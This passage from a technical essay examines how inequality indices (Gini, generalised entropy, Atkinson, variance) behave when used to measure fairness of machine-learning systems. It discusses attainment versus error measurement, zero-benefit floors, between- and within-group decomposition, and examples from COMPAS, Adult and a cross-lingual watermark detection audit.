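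The lender could also approve a random share q of applicants. Let p be the share who would repay. On average, a share p(1 − q) of applicants then get a benefit of 0, a share (1 − p)q get 2, and the rest get 1. With p at 0.1, GE(2) rises to about 0.105 when q is 0.26 and then falls, so its minimum is at either q = 0 or q = 1. Whenever fewer than half the applicants would repay, the minimum is at q = 1, where the lender approves everyone. This policy becomes less accurate as p falls. If one applicant in a thousand would repay, approving everyone is the least unequal policy but is right only 0.1 per cent of the time, while rejecting everyone is the most accurate and is right 99.9 per cent of the time.

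Speicher and colleagues conclude that fairness and accuracy can conflict, but prove that the conflict disappears if a perfect classifier is available, since it gives everyone a benefit of 1. The example seems to show a problem with the measure more than a fact about fairness. Approving everyone instead of refusing everyone adds 1 to each person's benefit, and every scale-invariant index, including the Gini, falls when everyone gains the same amount.

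The same paper criticises an earlier definition of individual fairness, by the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, because a court could satisfy it by releasing every defendant. The new measure has a somewhat similar weakness. In this example it ranks universal approval first, although the index is still above zero and so does not rate that outcome as perfectly fair. The example is from the appendix, but the effect also appears in the paper's experiments on real data, where measured inequality kept rising as imperfect classifiers refused more people.

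The variance, which does not divide by the mean, gives a more sensible result. In this example it equals p(1 − p) + q(1 − q), so refusing everyone and approving everyone tie. A lender could then choose between them on accuracy.

### Success or failure?

If two groups have equal false positive rates, they also have equal rates of correct refusal, so a test of whether a classifier is fair gives the same result with either rate. But the choice of rate matters when we compare how unequal two classifiers are.

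An example from Speicher and colleagues shows this, although they use it to make another point. Of the people who should be refused, 70 per cent belong to group A and 30 per cent to group B. Classifier D wrongly approves 80 per cent of these people in group A and 60 per cent in group B, while classifier E wrongly approves 60 per cent in group A and 80 per cent in group B. The table treats each person's benefit as their group's rate of wrongful approval.

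| | Classifier D | Classifier E |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rates, A and B | 0.8, 0.6 | 0.6, 0.8 |
| Correct refusal rates, A and B | 0.2, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.2 |
| GE(2) of correct refusal rates | 0.062 | 0.036 |
| GE(2) of false positive rates | 0.0077 | 0.0096 |
| Variance of either rate | 0.0084 | 0.0084 |

Classifier D is more unequal than E if we measure correct refusals, but less unequal if we measure false positives. The two classifiers have the same variance but different means. D correctly refuses 26 per cent of these people and E correctly refuses 34 per cent, so compared with E, D's spread is larger relative to its rate of correct refusals and smaller relative to its rate of false positives.

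Speicher and colleagues compute only the values for correct refusals. They present the difference between D and E as an advantage of their measure, because a simple comparison of false positive rates would ignore group sizes. But group sizes affect the comparison here only by changing the mean, so the index partly measures how often each classifier is wrong.

This problem is likely to come up whenever a system improves. Suppose a speech recogniser has two equally large groups of users. The old version gets 80 per cent of words right for one group and 90 per cent for the other, and the new version gets 96 and 99 per cent right. Its developer can correctly say that the gap in accuracy has shrunk from ten points to three. A critic can also correctly say that the first group used to get twice as many errors as the second and now gets four times as many. Either of them can cite the Gini index,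 which falls from 0.029 to 0.008 when calculated on correct words but rises from 0.167 to 0.300 when calculated on errors.

### What health economists did about it

Health economists have long argued about this, because they can describe the same population by its health (attainments) or its ill-health (shortfalls). *When the technical is also normative* gives an example using the concentration index, which measures how far a quantity is concentrated among people of higher socioeconomic status. In the same population, the index is 0.095 for health and −0.152 for ill-health. One would expect the sign to change, but not the size.

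Erreygers (2009), in *Can a single indicator measure both attainment and shortfall inequality?*, called the classical measures one-sided and derived two that work for both attainments and shortfalls. These are the variance and the absolute Gini, which is half the average gap between two people, not divided by the mean. Both are absolute indices, which don't change when everyone gains the same amount. Economists call scale-invariant indices, such as those in the previous section, relative.

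Erreygers wanted the index to have exactly the same value for attainments and shortfalls. In *On the Consistent Measurement of Attainment and Shortfall Inequality*, Lambert and Zheng (2010) require only that if country A has more inequality in attainments than country B, it also has more in shortfalls. They prove that no relative index can meet even this weaker condition, which rules out the Gini, the Atkinson index and the whole generalised entropy family.

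Only some absolute indices meet the condition. One group applies a function to each person's difference from the mean and averages the results. An index in this group is consistent only if the function gives the same value to people who are equally far above and below the mean. The variance is consistent because it squares the differences.

The drawback of that symmetry is that the variance is 0.03 for both of the earlier systems, P and Q, although every transfer-sensitive index rates P more unequal. Lambert and Zheng prove that no index of the variance's type can be both consistent and transfer sensitive. They explain that extra concern for people with little of something makes sense if the thing is good, but not if it is errors, because the people with the fewest errors are the best served.

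The variance is also the only consistent index that splits exactly into between-group and within-group parts.

Bosmans (2016), in *Consistent comparisons of attainment and shortfall inequality*, shows that the consistency condition combines two demands. The measures for attainments and shortfalls must agree on rankings, which is reasonable, and they must be identical, which is too strict. Dropping the second demand allows any index again. For example, someone who uses the Atkinson index on success rates can handle error rates by first subtracting them from 1. The rankings then agree because the calculation is the same.

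This resolves the logical problem, but an evaluator must still decide whether to start from successes or errors. *Using Inequality Measures to Incorporate Environmental Justice into Regulatory Analyses* advises regulators to define the health state the same way for both options they are comparing. This is good advice, but two regulators could follow it and still reach opposite conclusions.

### Dividing by the largest possible inequality

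Another weakness of absolute indices is that they tend to fall as the average success rate approaches 1, because no rate can exceed 1 and people therefore have less room to differ. The standard deviation for the imaginary speech recogniser falls from 0.050 to 0.015, and some fall would be hard to avoid at an average of 97.5 per cent.

Permanyer, Seth and Yalonetzky (2025), in *Inequality Measurement for Bounded Variables*, propose dividing measured inequality by the largest value it could have at the same mean. Inequality is greatest when everyone is at one of the two limits, as when a system always works for some users and never for the rest, because no transfer from a worse-served to a better-served person is then possible. They argue that all such distributions should count as equally unequal, whatever the mean, and borrow the philosopher Larry Temkin's analogy of two judges who take bribes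 in every case they try, who can be equally corrupt even if one tries fewer cases.

For rates between 0 and 1, with mean μ, their two main examples are

normalised standard deviation = standard deviation / √(μ(1 − μ))

normalised Gini = absolute Gini / (μ(1 − μ))

Both give the same value for successes and errors. Permanyer and colleagues apply the first one to hepatitis B immunisation in 152 countries, where the average rate rose from 4 per cent in 1990 to 88 per cent in 2012. In the early years, inequality rose according to the standard deviation, fell according to the coefficient of variation (a relative measure), and was stable according to the normalised standard deviation. It later fell on all three measures.

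The two normalised measures can also disagree with each other, as they do for the speech recogniser.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Success rates of the two groups | 0.80, 0.90 | 0.96, 0.99 |
| Gini of successes | 0.029 | 0.008 |
| Gini of errors | 0.167 | 0.300 |
| Standard deviation of either | 0.050 | 0.015 |
| Normalised standard deviation of either | 0.140 | 0.096 |
| Normalised Gini of either | 0.196 | 0.308 |

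The normalised standard deviation falls while the normalised Gini rises, although both satisfy all of Permanyer and colleagues' axioms. Their method also excludes every Atkinson index and every generalised entropy index except GE(2), so evaluators who use it have to give up the indices most sensitive to the people served worst.

Probably no index settles the matter for rates like these. The absolute gap is easy to understand, and it is the same whether the evaluator counts successes or errors. But it should appear next to the rates, because a ten-point gap between success rates of 5 and 15 per cent means that one group has three times the success rate of the other, while between 85 and 95 per cent it means that one group has three times the error rate.

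### One right-or-wrong outcome per person

Many datasets contain a single prediction for each person. If a correct prediction has a benefit of 1 and a wrong one 0, the distribution of benefits depends only on the share of correct predictions, which is the accuracy, p.

Two people drawn at random differ with probability 2p(1 − p), and their gap is then 1. Dividing by twice the mean gives the Gini:

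G = 2p(1 − p) / 2p = 1 − p

The Gini is therefore just the error rate. The variance of the list is p(1 − p), so

GE(2) = p(1 − p) / 2p² = (1 − p) / 2p

The Theil index is ln(1/p), and the Atkinson index at ε = 0.5 is 1 − p again. All four depend only on accuracy and fall as it rises. A paper that reported both the accuracy and the Gini of such a list would report the same result twice, and its finding that more accurate models are also more equal would be true by definition.

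A Gini computed from single outcomes can be misleading, as the three models for a hundred users show. Model 3 has the same success rate for every user, while Model 1 does not. But when each user makes only one request, the Gini is about 0.35 for Model 3 and about 0.16 for Model 1. This reverses the order because a failed request has the same effect on the index whether the user was unlucky or the model serves that user badly.

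None of the remedies from health economics helps here. A list of ones and zeros always has the largest inequality possible for its mean, so both normalised indices equal 1 for every system that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. The variance is the same at 90 per cent accuracy as at 10 per cent. If the evaluator measures the distribution of errors instead, the Gini equals the accuracy, p, so more accurate systems look more unequal.

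Speicher and colleagues' individual measure partly avoids the problem. It has three possible benefit values, so the index also depends on the balance between false positives and false negatives. When the two errors are equally common, the index is half the error rate, as it was for C₁ and C₂.

A better solution is to test each user many times and use their success rate as the benefit, or to average over the members of each group. Chance still inflates measured inequality when there are few tests. With ten requests per user, the measured GE(2) would be about 0.027 for Model 3 and 0.019 for Model 1, so Model 3 would still look more unequal even though it is perfectly equal. With a hundred requests per user, the values are about 0.003 and 0.011, which ranks the models correctly.

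### Zeros and floors

The mean log deviation and the Atkinson index with ε of 1 or more fail if even one benefit is zero. With the function b = ŷ − y + 1, every false negative has a benefit of zero, and almost every real classifier produces some false negatives. Fidelity's *About Algorithmic Fairness*, the documentation for a software library that measures fairness, combines this benefit function with generalised entropy formulas that include α = 0. The α = 0 formula takes the logarithm of every benefit, so it has no finite value if there is even one false negative.

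Some inequality indices are undefined at zero, and a common fix is to replace zeros with a very small number, or floor. For these indices, *Fairboard* shifts the lowest score to 10⁻⁶. The result may depend on which floor the evaluator picks, for example when a system has a success rate of 0.9 for 99 users and fails one user completely.

| Index | Floor of 10⁻³ | Floor of 10⁻⁶ | No floor |
|---|---|---|---|
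| Gini | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| GE(2) | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Atkinson, ε = 0.5 | 0.009 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Atkinson, ε = 1 | 0.056 | 0.119 | 1 |
| Atkinson, ε = 2 | 0.899 | 0.9999 | 1 |
| GE(0), mean log deviation | 0.058 | 0.127 | infinite |

At ε = 1, the Atkinson index more than doubles when the floor changes from a thousandth to a millionth, even though a user with a success rate of one in a million is, for practical purposes, no worse off than one with a rate of one in a thousand. Each time the floor becomes a thousand times smaller, the geometric mean of the hundred benefits falls by about another 7 per cent, and there is no natural point at which to stop lowering the floor.

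At ε = 2 the index is close to 1 with either floor. Taken literally, this means the system is hardly better than one that fails everybody, although 99 of its 100 users get what they want nine times out of ten. Few people are that averse to inequality. Atkinson devised the index with incomes in mind, and hardly anyone lives on nothing, whereas software can easily fail someone every time.

An evaluator who expects zeros could use the Gini, a generalised entropy index with α above 0, or an Atkinson index with ε below 1, all of which are finite at zero. A small floor hardly changes the ones in the table. If there is good reason to use a higher ε, the floor should at least be based on the test's resolution. With a thousand requests per user, the lowest success rate above zero that the test could record is 0.001, so a floor of 10⁻⁶ would imply more precision than the test has. Reporting the index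 with two floors would show readers how much the result depends on the floor.

Negative benefits are harder to deal with. A patient who takes the wrong dose because of a mistranslated prescription may be worse off than if they had never used the translator, so their benefit should arguably be negative. The Atkinson index and most generalised entropy indices have no sensible value when some benefits are negative. Adding a constant to everyone's benefit makes the numbers positive, but it can change which system is more unequal, as in the example of the strict and lenient lenders. The variance and the absolute Gini can be calculated with negative numbers, and adding a constant does not change them.

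## How much inequality lies between groups, and how much within them?

An evaluator can split an index computed over individuals into between-group and within-group components. This gives some information about which groups the badly served people belong to, which the index alone does not show. The between-group component is the inequality that would remain if everyone received their group's mean benefit. The within-group component is a weighted sum of the inequality inside each group. The between-group component is often small for reasons that have little to do with how the groups fare, so the result is easy to misread.

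### Splitting the index

Suppose a system has four users. The two in group X have success rates of 0.4 and 0.8, and the two in group Y have success rates of 0.6 and 1.0. The group means are 0.6 and 0.8, and the overall mean is 0.7.

The derivation for generalised entropy starts with one person i in group g, which has n_g members and a mean benefit of μ_g. The person's benefit relative to the overall mean is a product of two ratios:

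bᵢ/μ = (bᵢ/μ_g) × (μ_g/μ)

Raising both sides to the power α, then subtracting 1 and rearranging, gives

(bᵢ/μ)^α − 1 = (μ_g/μ)^α × [(bᵢ/μ_g)^α − 1] + [(μ_g/μ)^α − 1]

The first bracket compares the person with their group, and the last compares the group with everyone. Now add this up over the members of the group and divide by nα(α−1), as in the formula for the index. The first bracket turns into the group's own index, GE_g(α), multiplied by a weight. The last bracket is the same for every member, so it appears n_g times. Adding up the groups gives

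GE(α) = Σ (n_g/n) × (μ_g/μ)^α × GE_g(α) + (1/(α(α−1))) × Σ (n_g/n) × [(μ_g/μ)^α − 1]

The first sum is the within-group component. The second is the value the index would have if everyone had their group's mean, so it is the between-group component. The two add up to the full index. For the four users, GE(2) is 0.051, of which 0.041 is within the groups and 0.010, or 20 per cent, is between them.

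For α = 0 the same trick works with logarithms, since ln(μ/bᵢ) = ln(μ/μ_g) + ln(μ_g/bᵢ), and α = 1 is similar.

The group weights depend on α. At α = 0 each group's weight is its share of the population, and at α = 1 it is its share of the total benefit. Jin, Gim and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Fair Empirical Risk Minimization with Generalized Entropy* that the weights add up to 1 only in these two cases. At α = 2 the weights are 0.37 for X and 0.65 for Y, so the same relative inequality counts almost twice as much inside Y, the better-served group. An evaluator who worries mainly about the worse-served group may not want this weighting.

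How much inequality falls when the developer closes the gap between the groups depends on how the gap is closed, and the fall may differ from the between-group component. If the developer multiplies everyone's benefit in X by one number and everyone's in Y by another so that the means become equal, GE(0) falls by exactly its between-group component. GE(2) falls by only 0.0076, because the scaling changes the weight it gives to inequality within each group. GE(2) falls by its full between-group component, 0.0102, if each user in X instead gains 0.1 and each user in Y loses 0.1.

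### Shorrocks's theorem

Shorrocks (1980), in *The Class of Additively Decomposable Inequality Measures*, derived every index that splits in this way, given some fairly weak conditions. In Jin and colleagues' list, they include the five axioms from earlier (anonymity, population invariance, scale invariance, the transfer principle and a value of zero at equality). The others are as follows:

- The index is continuous and smooth, in the sense that its second derivatives are continuous.
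- It is never negative, and it is zero only when everyone has the same benefit.
- For every way of dividing the population into groups, the index equals a weighted sum of the groups' own indices plus the index of the list of group means. The weights may depend only on the sizes and means of the groups.

The generalised entropy indices are the only ones that meet all these conditions, up to a constant multiplier. *On a Class of Additively Decomposable Inequality Measures* describes them as a single-parameter family that includes both of Theil's formulas and the squared coefficient of variation, which is twice GE(2).

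The derivation above suggests why the family is so small. It worked because a power of a product is the product of the powers, and the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Hardly any other functions split products in this way.

Speicher and colleagues cite the theorem as showing that generalised entropy is the only differentiable family of indices with population and scale invariance. Their version omits the theorem's condition about groups. Without that condition, the Atkinson index would be a counterexample.

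Bourguignon (1979) observes in *Decomposable Income Inequality Measures* that decomposable indices differ only in how they weight inequality within groups.

Shorrocks (1984), in *Inequality Decomposition by Population Subgroups*, required only that total inequality can be calculated from the size, mean and inequality of each group, even if it isn't a sum of within-group and between-group parts. The only indices that meet this weaker condition are decomposable indices and increasing transformations of them. The Gini fails it, but the Atkinson index meets it because it is an increasing transformation of the generalised entropy index with α = 1 − ε.

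### Why the Gini leaves a remainder

The Gini is an average over pairs of people, so an obvious way to split it is by whether the two people belong to the same group. For the four users, the Gini is 0.179. Pairs from the same group contribute 0.071, and pairs from different groups contribute 0.107.

However, the between-group component is meant to be the inequality that would remain if everyone had their group's mean, and the Gini of 0.6, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.8 is 0.071. That leaves 0.036 unaccounted for. This remainder comes entirely from one pair, in which the user with 0.8 in group X is better served than the user with 0.6 in group Y, although X has the lower mean. When we compare group means, this user's lead partly cancels the deficits in the other cross-group pairs, whereas averaging absolute gaps counts every gap in full.

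Economists call the remainder the overlap term. It is zero if everyone in one group is better served than everyone in the other, and it grows as the groups mix. It belongs to neither component, since a change inside one group can alter it. This is why the Gini for six incomes could fall in the earlier example when inequality rose among three of them and nothing else changed. *Inequality decompositions* requires, at minimum, that any index used to compare groups rise when inequality inside one group rises and each group's representative income stays the same.

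### Atkinson's index multiplies

The Atkinson index has no remainder, but its parts combine by multiplication. At ε = 1 the equally distributed equivalent is the geometric mean, which is 0.566 for group X and 0.775 for group Y. Suppose every user received their own group's equivalent. By Atkinson's standard this would be just as good as the actual distribution, yet the average benefit would be 0.670 instead of 0.700. Inequality within the groups therefore wastes 4.3 per cent of the benefit. Replacing 0.566 and 0.775 with a single equivalent for everyone lowers the average again, to 0.662, which is another 1.2 per cent. The general rule is

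1 − A = (1 − A_within) × (1 − A_between)

For the four users, 0.957 × 0.988 is 0.946, so the Atkinson index is 0.054.

The between-group part here compares the groups' equivalents, not their means, so a group with the same average as another but more internal inequality counts as worse off. Foster and Shneyerov (1999), in *A general class of additively decomposable inequality measures*, develop this idea for a wider class of indices, replacing the ordinary mean in both components with a generalised one. An evaluator who prefers ordinary means can compute the between-group part from the group means of 0.6 and 0.8, which gives 0.010, and obtain the within-group part by division.

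### Two classifiers and ten people

The two classifiers in Speicher and colleagues' example show what a group-level measure can miss. The benefits below are calculated with their function b = ŷ − y + 1, so a wrongful refusal scores 0 and an undeserved approval scores 2.

| | Classifier C₁ | Classifier C₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits in group 1 | 1, 1 (mean 1) | 0, 2 (mean 1) |
| Benefits in group 2 | 1, 0, 2, 2 (mean 1.25) | 2, 0, 1, 1 (mean 1) |
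| Benefits in group 3 | 1, 1, 1, 0 (mean 0.75) | 0, 2, 1, 1 (mean 1) |
| Between-group GE(2) | 0.025 | 0 |
| Within-group GE(2) | 0.175 | 0.300 |
| Total GE(2) | 0.200 | 0.300 |

(The paper's own illustration prints the benefits for C₁ with the sign reversed, so that a wrongful refusal counts as 2. With a mean of 1 this makes no difference to GE(2).)

An auditor who looked only at the between-group component would choose C₂, which has no inequality between the groups. But C₂ makes more mistakes than C₁ and is wrong about both people in group 1. It wrongly approves one and wrongly refuses the other, so their average benefit is exactly 1.

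Jin and colleagues define a stricter condition, equal prediction, which requires the share of people wrongly refused and the share wrongly approved to be the same in every group. The between-group component is then always zero. But the component can also be zero when equal prediction fails, as in C₂, where each kind of mistake affects half of group 1 but only a quarter of each of the other two groups.

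If the benefit is approval instead, total inequality is 0.5 for both C₁ and C₂, but the between-group component is zero for C₁ and 0.1 for C₂, so the auditor would prefer C₁.

### The cost of minimising only one part

Speicher and colleagues prove a general version of this point in their Proposition 3.3. Among all classifiers that reach some required level of accuracy, let T be the one with the lowest total inequality and B the one with the lowest between-group inequality. (If several tie for the lowest total, T is the one among them with the lowest between-group inequality.) If T and B differ in between-group inequality, then B has more within-group inequality and more total inequality than T.

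B has less between-group inequality than T, because B minimises it. B also has more total inequality. If its total were no higher than T's, B would also minimise the total, and the tie-breaking rule would have picked it over T. Since B has less inequality between groups but more overall, it must have more within them.

This is nearly the same as the fact that minimising one part of a sum does not usually minimise the sum. It does not mean that narrowing a gap between groups always makes things worse. Developers rarely start from T. They start from a classifier trained for accuracy, and moving from there towards B could lower both components.

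To see what happens from a realistic starting point, the researchers trained logistic regression models on the COMPAS data using Zafar and colleagues' method for equalising error rates. They targeted false negatives, here meaning defendants labelled high-risk who would not reoffend, and compared white defendants with everyone else. The method limits how strongly a person's race may correlate with a measure of how badly the model misjudges them. The researchers tightened this limit in 20 steps, from no constraint to the strictest possible.

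Inequality between the groups fell, but inequality among white defendants rose almost continuously. Total inequality rose over part of the range, roughly as the limit tightened from 80 to 60 per cent of its original value, and at some settings it was higher than without any constraint. The conflict can therefore occur in practice, though this result comes from one method on one dataset.

### How large was the between-group part?

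The same paper measured the two components for ordinary classifiers trained only for accuracy. It used data on 5,786 defendants from COMPAS and 44,434 people from the Adult income dataset, where the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The researchers trained three standard kinds of classifier on 70 per cent of the data and tested them on the rest, repeating this for ten random splits. They then varied the share of people each classifier refused, from nobody to everybody, and computed GE(2) with groups defined by gender and race together.

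The between-group part was tiny. For logistic regression on COMPAS, it never exceeded about 0.01, while total inequality reached almost 0.6.

That comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat, because the two maxima need not occur at the same threshold and the second comes from a useless classifier that labels everyone high-risk. The roughly 55 per cent of defendants who did not reoffend then have a benefit of 0 and the rest have 1, which gives a GE(2) of 0.61. When logistic regression was right 66 per cent of the time, total inequality was 0.145, so the between-group share could have been as high as 7 per cent, which is still small.

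On the Adult data, between-group inequality rose and fell as the classifiers refused more people. For most classifiers, it was almost zero when they refused about a fifth of people, peaked again near half, and was highest when they refused everyone. The most accurate threshold had some of the lowest between-group inequality on Adult, but not on COMPAS.

More usefully for developers, models with similar accuracy and total inequality can differ in how much of that inequality lies between groups. On COMPAS, a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) had an accuracy of 65 per cent and a total inequality of 0.134, close to the figures for logistic regression, but a much smaller part of its inequality lay between genders. By choosing the random forest, a developer could reduce the gap between men and women with almost no loss of accuracy.

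### Finer groups, larger shares

The between-group share of inequality increased when Speicher and colleagues added age to gender and race, which created more and smaller groups. By their Proposition 3.4, splitting existing groups further can never decrease this share.

To see why, an evaluator can replace each person's benefit with the mean of their small group, for example young white women. The inequality of this new list is the between-group component for the small groups. If the evaluator then splits the list by race alone, its between-group part is the component for race, and its within-group part is zero or more. The component for the small groups is therefore at least as large as the one for race. If the evaluator keeps dividing groups until every person is a group of one, the between-group share reaches 100 per cent.

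Sometimes the increase reveals a real problem, which researchers call fairness gerrymandering. If a lender has equal numbers of Black women, Black men, white women and white men among its applicants, and approves all the Black men and white women and nobody else, then half of each gender and half of each race get loans. The between-group share is zero by gender and zero by race, but 100 per cent when applicants are grouped by both.

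But the share also rises when the extra groups mean nothing. If an evaluator assigns n people at random to K groups, the expected between-group share of GE(2) is

(K − 1) / (n − 1)

If the ten people were split into three groups at random, the expected between-group share would be 2/9, or 22 per cent, which is more than the 12.5 per cent found for C₁. In a COMPAS test set of about 1,700 people, the expected share for six random groups is 0.3 per cent. A share of 12.5 per cent can therefore mean that the groups don't matter when the sample is small, while 2 per cent can be several times the chance level when it is large.

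### What does a small share show?

Differences between groups often account for a small share of income inequality too, according to Foster and colleagues. In Malaysia in the 1970s, differences between ethnic groups made up only 15 per cent of total inequality, and the economist who calculated this advised the government to focus on inequality within the groups.

The economist Ravi Kanbur has warned that such results make it easy to neglect inequality between groups. Which component to tackle first depends not only on its size but also on which policies are available and what they cost. Groups can also matter in their own right. Similarly, if a speech recogniser works badly for one accent, more recordings of that accent might close the gap cheaply, whereas the developer may not know why the system fails scattered individuals.

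Another reason for small between-group shares with AI systems is that many datasets record only one right-or-wrong outcome per person. Chance variation in these outcomes counts mostly as inequality within groups. In Model 1 from the hundred-user example, all the true inequality lies between the groups, but the measured between-group share is much lower when each user makes only a few requests.

| Requests per user | Expected between-group share of GE(2), Model 1 |
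|---|---|
| 1 | 11% |
| 10 | 55% |
| 100 | 92% |
| True success rates | 100% |

Speicher and colleagues suggest that the between-group part is small because there are far fewer groups than individuals. Another possible explanation, based on the table, is that COMPAS and Adult have one prediction per person.

*Reinterpreting between-group inequality* (Elbers, Lanjouw and Mistiaen, 2008) divides the actual between-group component by the largest one attainable with the same benefits and the same number and sizes of groups. The usual share divides it by total inequality, which the between-group component can equal only if everyone within each group receives the same benefit. With only a few large groups, there is normally no way to arrange people so that this happens.

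With one group of two and two groups of four, the between-group component for C₁ is largest when both 0s are in the small group, four 1s are in the next and the remaining people are in the last (or the mirror image of this). That maximum is 0.15. The actual component, 0.025, is 17 per cent of the maximum, compared with 12.5 per cent of total inequality.

In an earlier version of the work, *Re-Interpreting Sub-Group Inequality Decompositions*, Elbers, Lanjouw and colleagues (2005) report that, across a large set of countries, this rescaling typically makes group differences look substantially more important. It can also change the ranking of countries. The rescaling has less effect on single outcomes. If each user of Model 1 makes one request, it raises the between-group share only from 11 to 14 per cent, because it corrects for group sizes but not for luck. It also does not subtract the share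 that random groups would produce.

### Watermarks in eleven languages

The chance level can also make a large share meaningless, as an audit of watermarks illustrates. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that developers build into a language model's output, for instance by making certain words more likely, so that a detector can identify the text as machine-made. In *Auditing Cross-Lingual Fairness in Language Model Watermarking*, Nemecek, Zafar and colleagues (2026) tested six watermarking schemes with three families of open-weight models in eleven languages. For each combination, they generated 500 texts with the watermark and 500 without. They did this once with base models, which continued translations of the same sentences, and once with models trained to follow instructions, which answered prompts written by native speakers.

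The benefit for a language was the share of watermarked texts that the detector caught, at a threshold where it wrongly flagged about 1 per cent of unwatermarked texts. Four of the six schemes had an average detection rate above 93 per cent on every base model. With instruction-tuned models, the average was below 70 per cent in 16 of the 18 combinations of scheme and model.

Other languages were sometimes better served than English. With one scheme, XSIR, on the base version of the Qwen model, the detector caught 82 per cent of Hindi texts and 17 per cent of English ones. Much of the problem came from using a single threshold for all languages. Setting a separate threshold for each language raised the average detection rate for XSIR on this model from 22 to 79 per cent.

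The researchers computed GE(2) over the eleven detection rates, weighting all languages equally regardless of number of speakers, and split it into inequality between and within language families. English and Dutch are Germanic, French, Spanish and Portuguese are Romance, and the other six languages were each the only one from their family. Excluding combinations with almost no inequality, an average of 89 per cent of the inequality was between families for base models and 88 per cent for instruction-tuned models.

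These figures are less decisive than they sound, because a family with one language cannot have any inequality inside it. With eleven languages in eight families, the formula for random groups gives 7/10, so an arbitrary grouping would already put about 70 per cent of the inequality between groups.

Nemecek and colleagues allowed for this with a permutation test. There are 4,620 ways to divide eleven languages into one group of three, one group of two and six groups of one. They recalculated the average between-group share for each, applying the same regrouping to every combination of scheme and model at once. For base models, 10 of the 4,620 groupings gave a share at least as high as the real families did, a p-value of 0.002. For instruction-tuned models, the p-value was 0.011. Both results remain significant after correction for four tests.

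The other two tests measured text quality by how closely watermarked text resembled unwatermarked text. For base models the between-family share was 69 per cent, no more than would be expected by chance. For instruction-tuned models the share was 91 per cent, but this was not significant after the correction, and the researchers do not claim a family pattern there.

The audit is less convincing on why detection follows families. It finds that a larger share of inequality lies between families than between scripts in every combination with non-negligible inequality, and takes this as a sign that the differences follow language family more than writing system. But every family in this sample uses a single script, so the families subdivide the script groups, and by Proposition 3.4 their share could not have been smaller than the share for scripts.

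The result also depends heavily on five European languages, because Germanic and Romance are the only families with more than one member. The real families beat random groupings if English resembles Dutch, and if French, Spanish and Portuguese resemble one another. That could happen because languages in the same family behave alike, or because all five do. Among these five alone, the median share of inequality between the two families was 36 per cent for base models and 24 per cent for instruction-tuned ones, compared with about 25 per cent expected by chance. For instruction-tuned models at least, this fits the second explanation better. In a further check on the same models, splitting Indo-European languages from the rest beat chance in 8 of 18 combinations, and splitting Latin from other scripts did so in only one.

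The between-family share can be very misleading without the results for each language. With XSIR on the instruction-tuned Qwen model, GE(2) was 3.79, far above any other value, and 99.9 per cent of it lay between families. The detector caught 42 per cent of Hindi texts and at most 2 per cent in any other language. Because Hindi is the only Indic language in the sample, one unusual language looks like a difference between families, as the researchers note.

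### When the share is beside the point

American hiring guidelines contain a four-fifths rule, which flags a group whose success rate is below 80 per cent of the best-served group's rate. Nemecek and colleagues also use this rule in their audit. Discrimination law does not require calculating what share of all inequality lies between groups.

Suppose a hiring tool selects 60 per cent of men and 45 per cent of women for interview, from equal numbers of each. The ratio of these rates is 0.75, so the tool fails the four-fifths rule, which requires at least 0.8. The difference between men and women makes up only 2.3 per cent of GE(2), because most of the inequality is between people who get an interview and people of the same gender who don't. The rule compares selection rates, so this small share would be irrelevant to an employer's defence.

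There is also a moral case for treating the gap between groups separately. When there are more applicants than jobs, somebody must be turned down, so hiring is to some extent meant to create inequality between successful and unsuccessful candidates, but it is not meant to give women a lower chance. Bad luck also tends to even out when a person applies to many employers, while a disadvantage tied to their gender recurs with each application. Speicher and colleagues accept that a focus on gaps between groups may be justified for legal reasons or to redress particular prejudices.

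Within-group inequality can still be harmful. C₂ treated its three groups equally on average by making mistakes in both directions, and wrongly refused some people. Part of what looks like inequality within a group may also lie between groups that nobody has recorded. For example, a speech recogniser might fail speakers of one dialect in a dataset that lists only age and gender. It seems best to report the gap between groups directly, along with each group's rate, and to use the decomposition to find out how much inequality the chosen groups leave unexplained.

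### Without group labels

Developers often do not know which groups their users belong to, and privacy rules may stop them from asking. *Group fairness without demographics using social networks* (Liu and Usunier, 2023) estimates between-group inequality from who is connected to whom. The method relies on homophily, people's tendency to form ties with others like themselves.

The method first computes a similarity score for every pair of people from their positions in the network. It then replaces each person's benefit with a weighted average of everyone's benefits that gives more weight to similar people, and computes a generalised entropy index of these averages. If similarity is 1 for two people in the same group and 0 otherwise, each average is the group mean and the index is the ordinary between-group component. With other similarities, each person belongs partly to several overlapping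 groups instead of to one. The paper proves that total inequality still splits exactly into two components in this case, provided that the weights on each person's benefit add up to 1 across all the averages.

Imperfect similarities can make inequality between groups look smaller than it is. In the example of the four users, suppose each average gives three quarters of its weight to a person's own group and a quarter to the other. The averages are then 0.65 for X and 0.75 for Y, half as far apart as the true means, so the measured between-group GE(2) is a quarter of the true value.

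The opposite error is also possible, because people form ties for many reasons. If friendships depend on musical taste as well as race, the index may include inequality between fans of different genres. Liu and Usunier derive bounds for a simplified case with two equal groups, on a scale where the largest possible inequality is 1. If the attribute of interest and all the others shape the similarities equally strongly, the measured value lies between a quarter of the true value and the true value plus a quarter of its distance from 1. A system with no inequality between the groups could score 0.25.

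The experiments started with favourable predictions concentrated in certain groups, and the method spread them across the network while changing as few predictions as possible. On a network of 1,222 American political blogs, it changed 32 per cent of the predictions, and inequality between liberal and conservative blogs fell from 0.85 to 0.04, although the method never used the political labels. Among 339 staff of a European research institution, it changed 29 per cent of the predictions, and inequality between departments fell from 2.45 to 0.09.

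Both networks divide clearly along group lines. On a scale from 0, where people form ties regardless of group, to 1, where they form ties only within their group, the blogs score 0.81 for politics and the staff 0.72 for department. In another dataset from the same paper, users of the music service Deezer score 0.02 for gender, so a network like that is almost no help in judging whether a system serves women worse than men.

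## Can inequality fall while nobody gains?

A developer can lower an inequality index by making a system worse for the people it serves best. In the example of the hundred users, replacing Model 2 with Model 3 cuts the Gini from 0.029 to zero, although groups A and B lose and group C gains nothing. Philosophers disagree about whether such a change improves anything. Some methods for making machine learning fairer reduce inequality in this way in practice.

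### The levelling-down objection

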